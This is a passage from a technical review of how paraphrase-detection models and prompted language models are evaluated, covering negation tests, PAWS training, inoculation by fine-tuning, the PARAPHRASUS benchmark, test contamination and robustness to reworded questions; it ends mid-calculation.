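A high cosine between a sentence and its negation is weak evidence by itself that a model fails to understand negation. *No means 'No'* (2022) found that three biomedical BERT-type models gave such pairs a cosine of about 0.99, and concluded that the models did not understand negation. But if the same models gave true paraphrases 0.995, their scores would still separate the two groups.

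The claim that encoders in general can't represent negation is therefore too strong. Frias's best two encoders separated reversals from paraphrases at equal overlap, and the encoders in ALEE detected negation more reliably than any other edit. These results don't show that the encoders Blagec and colleagues tested can represent negation. Those encoders were older and simpler, several largely ignored word order, and nobody has tested them with overlap matched. Blagec and colleagues called their result preliminary and ran no significance test because they had so few pairs.

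Their result is still a good guide to ordinary text, where paraphrases and reversals are not matched for word overlap. A website may still score a question and its near-verbatim reversal as more similar than the question and a freely worded duplicate, even if its encoder represents the negation.

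## Whether training on perturbed pairs teaches meaning

Many models fail perturbation tests because their training data has too few pairs that are worded alike but differ in meaning, or are worded differently but mean the same thing. An obvious remedy is to add such pairs. If the score then rises, the model may have learned the distinction being tested, such as how word order changes meaning, or it may have learned regularities that come from the way researchers made the pairs. New pairs made in the same way have the same regularities, so a high score on them is consistent with both explanations.

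### Adding PAWS pairs to QQP

Zhang and colleagues added 11,988 pairs from the Quora part of PAWS to the ordinary QQP training data and retrained their six models. The table shows results on the development pairs from the same part of PAWS. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 31% for a random ranking.

| Model | Accuracy, QQP only | Accuracy, QQP and PAWS | Area, QQP and PAWS |
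|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 29.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| BiLSTM | 34.8% | 57.6% | 52.3% |
| ESIM | 38.9% | 66.5% | 48.1% |
| DecAtt | 33.3% | 67.4% | 51.1% |
| DIIN | 32.8% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| BERT | 33.5% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

After retraining, BERT's accuracy on ordinary QQP stayed at 90.5%. Some of the other models' gains are smaller than they look. About 69% of the perturbed Quora pairs are non-paraphrases, so a program that always answered "not paraphrase" would be more accurate than the retrained BiLSTM, ESIM and DecAtt. These three models did learn something, since their areas under the precision-recall curve are well above the 31% expected by chance, but only DIIN and BERT are clearly more accurate than always answering "not paraphrase".

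The bag-of-words model gained only one point. An encoder that counts only single words gives "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" the same vector. Training can change the weight of each word, but it changes both vectors in the same way, so their cosine stays at 1. The encoder must therefore label every pure swap a paraphrase, whether or not the swap changes the meaning. Zhang and colleagues' version also records adjacent word pairs, so it captures some word order, but this evidently did not help.

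DecAtt matches words without regard to order, then passes the result to a classifier. It can learn to reject pairs with identical words, but it has only the sentences' words, not their order, to distinguish swaps that change the meaning from those that don't. After training on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, it reached 57.1% accuracy on that part, barely above the 55.8% from always answering "not paraphrase". Replacing its word vectors with ones from a network that processes words in sequence raised accuracy to 68.6%.

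Even the models that can represent word order needed thousands of examples. The areas under the curve for BERT and DIIN rose from about 30% with no PAWS training pairs to 74% with 6,000, and were still rising when the pairs ran out.

Pushp, Prajapati and Sarma (2026), in *R-DEIM Net*, trained a small model with 76 million parameters that gained much less. It scored 90.1% on QQP. On PAWS, it scored 53.5% before any PAWS training and 68.8% afterwards, at most 13 points above the score from always giving the same answer. Its small size alone can't explain this, since DIIN has only 590,000 parameters. Pushp and colleagues suspect that the model relies too heavily on local patterns of matching words.

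Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on Quora questions helps with Wikipedia sentences, and vice versa. The table gives DIIN's areas under the curve. On the Wikipedia part, a random ranking would score about 44%.

| PAWS pairs added to QQP | Quora part | Wikipedia part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Quora | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| Wikipedia | 58.5% | 92.9% |
| Wikipedia and extra swaps | 70.6% | 93.5% |
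| Quora and Wikipedia | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| Quora, Wikipedia and extra swaps | 89.9% | 93.8% |

Training on pairs from either source improves results on the other, so DIIN learned more than facts about particular questions. But the same swapping program produced pairs for both sources. Adding the extra swapped Wikipedia pairs to the main Wikipedia training set raised the area under the curve by 12 points on the Quora test and by less than one point on the Wikipedia test. The extra pairs may have helped by making the training data more like the Quora test, which consists entirely of swaps, or just by making the training set larger.

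### Signs of the recipe

In the Wikipedia part, a pair's label can usually be predicted from how the pair was made. Most swapped pairs are non-paraphrases and nearly all back-translations are paraphrases, so a model that recognised which program had produced a pair would be right about nine times in ten without comparing meanings. BERT scored about the same, 90.4%. Zhang and colleagues built another 656,000 pairs, labelled them only by how they were made, and trained the models on those first. BERT's score then rose to 91.9%, and ESIM's rose from 67.2% to 81.9%.

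BERT probably learned more than how the pairs were made, though. The Quora part has no back-translations, so a model that only recognised swaps would label every pair "not paraphrase" and score about 69%. After training on Quora pairs, BERT scored 85.0% on that part.

When raters corrected a swapped sentence, they sometimes restored the original by accident, creating a pair of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues removed these pairs from the test data but kept them for training, because a model trained without them would give identical sentences low scores. This is another clue that the model may learn to reject any pair with exactly the same words, since a model that had learned why a swap changes the meaning should not need identical pairs in its training data.

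Michail and colleagues found a related problem with a PAWS-trained model, which accepted too many pairs in other datasets as paraphrases. PAWS has no pairs of unrelated sentences, so they made some by replacing one sentence in a non-paraphrase pair with a random one. Adding these easy pairs to the training data seemed to help the model on other datasets. Relabelling the training pairs with Llama 3 suggested that most of the original labels were correct, so bad labels are an unlikely cause. They speculate that the model overfitted to how the PAWS pairs were made.

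### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to investigate why a model fails a test. A researcher takes a model trained on ordinary data and continues its training on a small number of perturbed examples, stopping when accuracy on ordinary development data has not improved for five passes. The researcher then tests the model on new ordinary and perturbed examples. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, and the last column of the table adds another possible explanation for each.

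| Outcome | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and ordinary accuracy holds | The original training data lacked such examples | The model learned the recipe |
| Both accuracies stay the same | The model can't learn the distinction | It had too few examples |
| Ordinary accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their share of each label | Training on perturbed examples alone made the model forget |

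Liu and colleagues trained two entailment models, ESIM and DecAtt, on perturbed pairs. One test added "and true is true" to the second sentence, and another added "and false is not true". Training on 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's accuracy gap on both tests. This suggests that the original data had too few examples of this kind, but each test adds the same phrase every time, so a model could learn to ignore that phrase without getting any better at handling word overlap or negation elsewhere.

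Neither model adapted much to misspellings. That could be a weakness of the models, but the inoculation may also have used too few examples. BERT and DIIN needed thousands of PAWS pairs to learn word order, so a trial with 100 might have suggested that they could not learn it at all.

On a test of reasoning about numbers, ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples and DecAtt with 750, but both became much less accurate on ordinary data. Liu and colleagues doubted that so few examples could teach arithmetic. They found that three rules, none of which compares any numbers, label 82% of the test correctly:

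- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
- Otherwise, answer "entailment".

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for a model that draws inferences from tables. Training RoBERTa-large on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on such examples but lowered it on the original tests. BERT's accuracy on QQP did not fall when Zhang and colleagues added PAWS pairs, perhaps because they trained it on both kinds of data together.

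Inoculation also needs both labels in the perturbed data. Liu and colleagues point out that if every example is a contradiction, as in one antonym test, the model can learn to always answer "contradiction". For the same reason, inoculation would be of little use for 31 of DuQM's 32 edit types.

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) found a case where the gap closed but the model had not learned the general rule. They trained BERT on entailment, then tested it on sentences such as "My marriage lasted more than 7 years", paired with versions that changed the number or the comparison. It scored 39.8%, but after training on 10,000 examples with varied numbers, it seemed to have mastered the task.

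Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. Even after 20,000 examples, it still scored below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, though the sentences came from the same templates. They suggest that BERT had mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers. This is plausible, since numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs.

BERT did better with a word-order rule, under which "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". It recognised only 2% of the contradictions in this test at first, and about 90% after training on up to 4,000 examples. It also handled verbs that were missing from the training examples. But for complex sentences, training on simple sentences worked less well than training on complex ones. How far a model generalises therefore depends on what changes between training and testing, and a single held-out set can't show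 this.

### The counterexamples already in QQP

QQP contains a few pairs like those in PAWS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 247 non-paraphrases in which both questions have exactly the same words. To measure their effect, they trained BERT on QQP together with several entailment datasets, then removed 228 of these pairs and trained it again. As a control, they removed 228 random pairs instead.

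| Training data | Accuracy, PAWS (Quora part) |
|---|---|
| QQP only | 36.1% |
| QQP and entailment data | 45.9% |
| The same, without 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3% |
| The same, without 228 QQP counterexamples | 38.2% |

Removing 228 of about 364,000 QQP pairs eliminated most of the gain from the entailment data. Tu and colleagues conclude that the extra data had helped BERT learn from the counterexamples in QQP, and that current models "do not extrapolate to unseen patterns".

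All four scores are still far below the 69% that a model would get by always answering "not paraphrase". The counterexamples may have taught BERT something about word order, or they may only have made it more likely to reject pairs with high overlap. Accuracy at a single threshold can't distinguish these two explanations.

The entailment data included HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates to catch models that treat high word overlap as entailment. Leaving HANS out of training lowered accuracy on PAWS by 0.6 points, compared with 1.7 and 3.6 points for leaving out two ordinary entailment datasets. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but they give no sign that unlearning the overlap shortcut in entailment carries over to paraphrase detection.

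Templates also make a test easier to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of PAWS pairs, the models improved slowly and had difficulty reaching about 90%.

### Training on synonym attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training on artificial edits helps with real questions. They used 159,503 pairs from PWWS and 64,086 from TextFooler, two programs that replace words with synonyms. They added each set separately to the LCQMC training data and trained RoBERTa-large on each mixture. The reviewed sets in the table contain only pairs that people accepted as natural and labelled by hand.

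| Test set | LCQMC only | With PWWS pairs | With TextFooler pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, unreviewed | 58.1% | 97.6% | 78.5% |
| TextFooler, unreviewed | 57.1% | 73.1% | 80.8% |
| PWWS, reviewed | 81.5% | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| TextFooler, reviewed | 87.8% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| CheckList, translated and reviewed | 76.9% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| DuQM | 73.8% | 75.2% | 71.4% |
| LCQMC | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

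Training on PWWS pairs raised accuracy on unreviewed PWWS output by 39.5 points but on the reviewed pairs by only 0.3. Training on TextFooler pairs lowered accuracy on the reviewed TextFooler pairs by 5.8 points, though that is about 12 answers in a set of 200 pairs. Accuracy on DuQM changed by less than three points in either direction.

The training labels probably explain part of this. The programs copy each label from the original pair, even when a replacement garbles the question or changes its meaning. A model can match those labels by learning to ignore odd replacements, which helps little with natural questions. Training on one program's output raised scores on the other's by 16 to 20 points, but both programs make the same kind of edit.

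### From one edit to another

A model that learns from PAWS that word order matters might also improve on antonyms or numbers. Few studies test this directly on paraphrase models. The closest is Cao's reweighting of sentence vectors, in which weights learned from simple negations helped little on SemAntoNeg.

The evidence from other tasks is better. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used examples that people had minimally edited to change the correct answer. They sorted the edits by type, trained RoBERTa on one type at a time and tested it on the others. The two tasks were entailment and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with training on the same amount of unedited data.

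| Task and training edit | Replaced word | Inserted words | Changed quantity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, replaced word | +4.5 | −6.3 | −4.5 | −3.3 |
| Entailment, inserted words | −7.3 | +4.4 | −8.1 | −14.3 |
| Questions, replaced word | +11.6 | +9.7 | +9.8 | +1.7 |
| Questions, negation | −2.6 | +8.3 | +0.8 | +10.3 |

Training on an edit helped with the same edit in all four rows. Its effect on other edits ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of almost 10. Of these edits, replacing words is the closest to an antonym swap. Training on it made RoBERTa worse at handling changed quantities in entailment but better in question answering.

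Joshi and He explain the losses with a simplified mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1, and x is a genuine clue to the label that the editors leave alone. In the original examples, x has an average of yμ, where μ is the strength of the clue. An edit elsewhere in the sentence reverses the label but leaves x as it was, so among edited examples with label y, the average of x is −yμ. With equal numbers of original and edited examples,

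average of x for label y = ½(yμ) + ½(−yμ) = 0

When the original and perturbed pairs are combined, a feature that the perturbation leaves unchanged no longer predicts the label, so the model learns to ignore it. For example, changing "eating" to "drinking" can turn an entailed sentence about two children into a contradiction. "Two" then appears equally often with both labels, and the model may later miss a change from "two" to "three".

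Transfer can also be positive. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) tested edits that change whom or what a question is about and edits that change what it asks about that person or thing. Training on either kind significantly improved results on the other.

Training on more types of edit seems to help. When Joshi and He added more types but kept the number of entailment examples at 1,400, accuracy on a different entailment dataset rose. But edited data may be no better than ordinary data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman found that it was no better for entailment, and that edited examples could make a model less robust on challenge tests.

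Edited data can also strengthen a shortcut. In Joshi and He's entailment data, the edits made "not" an even stronger sign of contradiction. On examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was about eight points lower after training on the edited data than on the unedited data.

PAWS could have a similar side effect. Its back-translations often replace a word without changing the meaning, so a model trained only on PAWS could learn that a changed word rarely matters. That would make it worse at judging pairs that differ by an antonym or a number. Training on QQP as well should reduce this risk, because many QQP non-paraphrases differ in a content word.

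## Large language models prompted to judge paraphrases

A prompted language model has no labelled pairs to learn from, so a wrong answer can mean either that it misread the sentences or that it applied a stricter or looser definition of paraphrase than the annotators did.

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, calls "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" approximately equivalent in many settings, since a listener can usually infer that both sentences are about the same animal. Under the strict definition they are not paraphrases, because a sick dog need not be a chihuahua. Whether a model is right to answer "no" therefore depends on which definition is used, and the prompt has to convey that choice.

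### Putting the definition in the prompt

Researchers can spell out the definition of a paraphrase in the prompt, but a longer prompt does not always give a clearer definition. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the prompt for a judging model requires that "Each query entails the other" and that both queries have the same correct answer. But it also allows new information if it is important and doesn't contradict the original. The original usually doesn't entail a query with important new information, so these criteria can conflict.

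There is also no known rule for wording these prompts well. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts for grading text with language models. The prompts differed in features such as whether they assigned the model a role, and no feature consistently raised the agreement between models.

How researchers read the model's answer also affects the results. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) labels "paraphrase" as A and "not paraphrase" as B, then compares the model's scores for the two letters as the next token and takes the higher-scoring one as the answer. This gives every pair of texts a score, so a researcher could move the decision threshold as with a classifier. But if the model generally preferred the letter A, it would seem to be using a loose definition of paraphrase.

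### PARAPHRASUS

Michail and colleagues built PARAPHRASUS after language models scored only slightly above chance on PAWS-X, the multilingual version of PAWS, and far below smaller models trained on PAWS. To find out whether the language models were really that poor at judging paraphrases, the researchers assembled ten datasets in three groups.

The first three datasets contain both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Five others contain no paraphrases, so any "yes" is an error. They come from entailment data, using only pairs labelled neutral or contradictory, and from collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. The last two, TRUE and SIMP, contain only paraphrases, so any "no" is an error. TRUE comes from the guidelines for a scheme that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The guidelines list sentences that should have the same graph, such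 as one saying that a boy wants a girl to believe him and another saying that he has "a desire to be believed" by her. SIMP pairs versions of a sentence written for different reading levels.

The table shows the error rates of two models. One is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, trained on English PAWS pairs from Wikipedia. The other is Llama 3 8B, prompted with the word "paraphrases".

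| Dataset | Pairs | Paraphrases | PAWS-trained model | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 14,000 | 44% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| MRPC | 1,730 | 67% | 33.4% | 23.6% |
| STS-H (new hard pairs) | 338 | 32% | 54.1% | 56.2% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 6,632 | 0% | 32.4% | 7.3% |
| ANLI (adversarial entailment) | 798 | 0% | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| XNLI (entailment, five languages) | 16,700 | 0% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
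| STS (similarity) | 706 | 0% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| SICK (relatedness) | 2,305 | 0% | 37.0% | 0.9% |
| TRUE (same meaning graph) | 167 | 100% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| SIMP (reading levels) | 600 | 100% | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The two models' results are nearly swapped between PAWS-X and STS. People had rated the STS pairs no higher than 3 on a similarity scale from 0 to 5, so the pairs clearly differ in meaning, but the PAWS-trained model called 46.6% of them paraphrases. A researcher who tested the models only on PAWS-X would have picked the one that does worse on six of the other nine datasets.

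The overall score averages the error rates within each group, then averages the three groups:

error = (E_mixed + E_none + E_all) / 3

Here E_mixed is the average error on the datasets with both labels, E_none on those without paraphrases, and E_all on those with only paraphrases. Llama scores 20.9% and the PAWS-trained model 27.5%, while a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%. Equal weighting stops the large datasets from dominating but gives small ones a lot of influence. The 167 pairs in TRUE account for a sixth of the score, while the 16,700 in XNLI account for a fifteenth.

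Michail and colleagues labelled the hard pairs themselves, using 338 STS pairs that people had rated between 4 and 5, a range that includes both paraphrases and near misses. A semantics researcher and a student labelled the pairs independently and disagreed on 56 of them (kappa = 0.63). They resolved 43 of the disagreements through discussion. The other 13 pairs were labelled non-paraphrases, on the reasoning that it is easier to argue that two sentences differ in meaning than that they match.

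Both models do very badly on this set. Since 68% of the pairs are non-paraphrases, always answering "no" gives an error rate of 32%, which is lower than the rate for any model or prompt the researchers tried. Agreement with the human labellers was low for Llama and close to zero for the PAWS-trained model.

### Three wordings

Michail and colleagues asked Llama whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". They also tested prompts with four labelled PAWS pairs as examples. The table gives error rates, with averages for the datasets that have only one label.

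| Prompt | No paraphrases | Only paraphrases | PAWS-X | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 37.6% | 27.9% |
| "expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 41.7% | 25.7% |
| "paraphrases", with PAWS examples | 2.1% | 31.6% | 39.0% | 44.7% | 24.2% |

The wording "the same content" was nearly as strict as "semantically equivalent", though the researchers had expected it to fall midway between the other two wordings. Adding the examples also made the model stricter. Every change that reduced false acceptances increased false rejections. No single level of strictness can suit all ten datasets, because MRPC's labels are looser than those of the hard pairs.

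Strictness doesn't explain every rejection, though. With all three wordings, Llama rejected the pair "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl", which are paraphrases under either definition. It also rejected the pair "looked up the answer" and "looked the answer up". BERT and RoBERTa had similar trouble with the passive in CheckList's templates.

Such unanimous failures were uncommon. In 92% of the cases where at least one prompt led to an error, another led to the right answer. But a loose prompt and a strict one will often disagree, and one of them must be right whenever they do, which makes the 92% figure less encouraging than it seems.

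Llama's errors on PAWS-X are probably mostly false acceptances. When the researchers had it label the English PAWS training pairs with the "paraphrases" prompt, it accepted 79% of them, although only 44% are paraphrases. So in every 100 pairs, it accepted at least 35 of the 56 non-paraphrases, or more than 60%. Llama therefore accepted most of the pairs with similar words and different meanings, even though it had never been trained to classify QQP pairs.

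### Easy negatives

By contrast, the PAWS-trained model handled reordered words well but accepted many pairs that were similar but not paraphrases. To correct this, Michail and colleagues tried different shares of the easy pairs mentioned earlier, in which a random sentence replaces one sentence of a non-paraphrase pair. The table shows the resulting error rates.

| Non-paraphrases made easy | PAWS-X | STS | No paraphrases, average | Only paraphrases, average | Overall |
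|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| 25% | 15.1% | 42.6% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 58.9% | 38.1% | 8.4% | 27.2% |
| 75% | 18.0% | 85.3% | 69.1% | 3.2% | 36.8% |

Replacing a quarter of the hard pairs with easy ones improved results by 1.2 points overall, a small gain given how considerably the model's results varied between training runs. Replacing more made the results worse. At 75%, the model could get most of its training non-paraphrases right just by noticing that the sentences were unrelated. It then accepted as paraphrases 85.3% of the STS pairs, which are related but different in meaning. Training data probably needs the pairs in between, which neither PAWS nor random sentences supply.

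### Newer models and leaked test pairs

Llama's near-chance result is dated and should not be taken as an estimate for today's leading models. Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, and Michail and colleagues ran a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. PAWS scores for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and recent work with PAWS-X often uses small models. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (2026), for example, tests models with 1 to 4.5 billion parameters.

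An older experiment suggests that size and training make a large difference. Wahle, Gipp and Ruas (2023), in *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection*, fine-tuned the original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on paraphrase tasks. Accuracy rose with size, and the models surpassed the reported human performance on PAWS, QQP and a set of tweets after additional training on types of paraphrase. The models learned from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done with only a prompt.

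Even a high score from a new model would be hard to interpret, because the PAWS-X test pairs have been on the internet since 2019. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, looked for signs that seven models had been trained on such data. Their test relies on the order of the examples in the published file. A model that has never processed the file should assign that order no higher probability than a random one, while a model trained on it may have partly memorised the order. They compared the published order with 768 random shuffles of each portion of the data, and counted a dataset as leaked if the p-value was below 1/769, or about 0.0013.

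PAWS-X failed this test for six of the seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the successor to the model in PARAPHRASUS. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) combines these results with earlier ones and lists PAWS-X as leaked in nine of ten models. Ahuja and colleagues tested seven datasets in all, and 45 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset came out positive, compared with about 0.06 expected by chance.

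The method assumes that the published order of the examples carries no information. If related examples sit next to each other in a file, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. The test also can't show how much of a dataset leaked, or whether the leak raised any score. Llama 3 8B did no better on PAWS-X than always answering "no", so if its training data also contained the pairs, they did not help it much.

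Reusing data from other tasks, as PARAPHRASUS does, reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers, since it may have seen a pair's entailment label but not a paraphrase label. Newly written pairs are safer still until they are published.

### Naming the change

Wahle and colleagues had models identify the type of change between two sentences, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which difference affected the model's judgment. They used a version of MRPC in which annotators had marked 26 types of change, such as a change of spelling, a synonym or a switch between active and passive. The types fall into six broader groups. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

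| Model | Paraphrase or not | Type of change | Group of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.1% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| RoBERTa | 68.3% | 62.5% | 62.9% |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 82.7% | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| DeBERTa | 83.0% | 65.0% | 67.9% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 90.4% | 76.8% | 78.1% |

All five models did better at the yes-or-no question than at naming the type of change. Wahle and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand what has changed between the sentences. The comparison is not quite fair, since choosing among 26 types is harder than choosing between two labels. No human score is available for naming types, so it is unclear how far 76.8% is from what people could achieve.

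The data also has few examples of the edits that perturbation tests use most. Of 16,813 marked changes, 4,733 are additions or deletions, but only 20 switch negation and 19 substitute a word with the opposite meaning. A model could name types of change well on this data and still fail to detect that "not high" has replaced "low".

Training on paraphrase types seemed to help with ordinary paraphrase detection. BERT's accuracy on QQP rose from 89.3% to 91.6% and its F1 from 72.1% to 88.6%. However, the lower scores come from a public leaderboard, and the two test sets must differ. With 10.7% errors and an F1 of 72.1%, paraphrases can make up at most about 25% of the pairs. With 8.4% errors and an F1 of 88.6%, they must make up at least 32%. The rise in F1 is therefore partly due to the larger share of paraphrases, and it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from learning types.

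In his thesis, Wahle argues that yes-or-no labels don't show why two sentences mean the same thing, and that models should express uncertainty where people disagree. This approach would suit pairs like the chihuahua and the dog. A model that reported "the second sentence is less specific" would be useful under both definitions, because the user could decide whether that difference matters.

### Judging two questions and answering them

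A model might correctly judge that two questions are equivalent and still answer them differently. It compares both questions in one prompt when judging them, but answers each in a separate prompt, where nothing requires it to connect them. A model can also give both questions the same answer without being able to tell that they mean the same thing. Tests with reworded questions therefore measure how consistently a model answers, which is only indirect evidence of how well it judges paraphrases.

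For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice tests, then gave all the versions to 34 models. On average, 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer across the six wordings. Most models were also less accurate on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved.

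Consistency alone was a poor measure of quality. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79). Several of the weakest models scored 22% to 27% on every test, about what a program would get by always choosing the same option, and such a program would be perfectly consistent. Because every edit in the study preserves the meaning, consistency alone can't show whether a model recognizes that the meaning is unchanged or just gives the same answer every time.

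Perfect consistency isn't always desirable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models simulate survey respondents, reports that people gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time. Eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time, which made them less like people.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from flawed paraphrases. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions. Automatic checks covered each paraphrase's length and whether it differed from the original, but not whether it kept the same meaning, and manual inspection found some paraphrases that added or left out information. Navarro Carranza also notes that memorised test questions could produce the same drop, since the reworded question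 no longer matches the memorised text.

A newer study, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), checked its edits more carefully and found smaller effects. It edited six multiple-choice tests. Reviewers judged that 99.8% of the sampled edits kept all the crucial information, and a language model did most of this reviewing. The table shows the points lost on the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over the tests.

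| Model | Typos, spacing and similar edits | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by less than a point, while typos lowered every model's score much more. GPT-5 was the exception on paraphrasing, but the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, so its result may not hold with full reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language.

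A loss of zero can hide many changed answers if new errors and corrections cancel out. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance in right and wrong answers into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from different versions of the same question:

brittleness = variance between versions of a question / total variance

A model with 50% accuracy scores 0 if it gets the same half of the questions right in every version, and 1 if it gets every question right in exactly half of its versions. Most of the open models scored around 0.5, and the two commercial ones above 0.25. A model that is right 99% of the time can also score high if its few errors are scattered over different questions, because nearly all its variance is then between versions.

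The two larger studies seem to disagree about whether rewording changes the ranking of models, but their methods differed. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every test. They ranked 34 models whose average accuracy ran from 24% to 87%, so most were too far apart to change places. Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases, but they ranked six open models, counted any change in the ranking, and included typos and stray punctuation among the edits.

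The most recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), used 136 simple tasks, each in four variants, to test 18 current models six times on every variant. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The logic of the task stays the same but the answer sometimes changes, so a model can't pass by giving the same answer every time.

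The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also estimated how often a model would be right on all of 16 tries, four for each variant of a task. For a variant with c right answers out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Multiplying the four variants' chances gives the score for the task. The measure is severe, since one wrong answer among a task's 24 tries lowers its score from 1 to 5/15, or 0.33. The five best models averaged 85.8%.

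If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in a minority of tasks. Most of the errors have little to do with wording, because 73% of all the models' wrong answers were failures of visual perception, in tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People also had trouble with some of the tasks, answering 90.8% of the original versions correctly on a single try.

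## What an accuracy gap shows and does not show

Chen and colleagues, whose BERT models sometimes rejected identical sentences, also tested one on the Quora part of PAWS. The model had labelled 90.1% of ordinary QQP pairs correctly, but it was right on only 32.9% of the PAWS pairs, an accuracy gap of 57 points. Researchers often explain such a gap with an argument that has three premises:

1. A model that compared meanings would label the perturbed pairs correctly.
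2. This model labels many of them wrongly.
3. A model that does not compare meanings relies on surface form.

If all three premises are true, the model relies on surface form. But the first assumes that the model and the annotators use the same definition of paraphrase, that the labels are right, that the edited sentences make sense, and that the decision threshold suits the new pairs. The second often rests on one accuracy figure from one training run. The third leaves out models that use meaning in part, for example by comparing word meanings but ignoring word order. In Shi and Huang's test, BERT evidently did more than count shared words.

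### The errors behind a score

Accuracy and F1 together show whether a model's errors were on paraphrases or non-paraphrases, which accuracy alone does not. The Quora part of PAWS has 677 test pairs, of which Peng and colleagues count 191 as paraphrases. That is 28.2%, slightly less than the 31.3% for the training and test pairs combined. A program that always answers "paraphrase" therefore has an accuracy of 28.2%, and one that always answers "not paraphrase" has an accuracy of 71.8%.

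Let TP be the number of paraphrases that a model accepts and E the number of pairs it labels wrongly. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E), so TP = F1 × E / (2(1 − F1))

BERT's exact accuracy was 32.94%, which is 223 right answers and 454 wrong ones. Its F1 was 42.68%, so

TP = 0.4268 × 454 / (2 × 0.5732) ≈ 169

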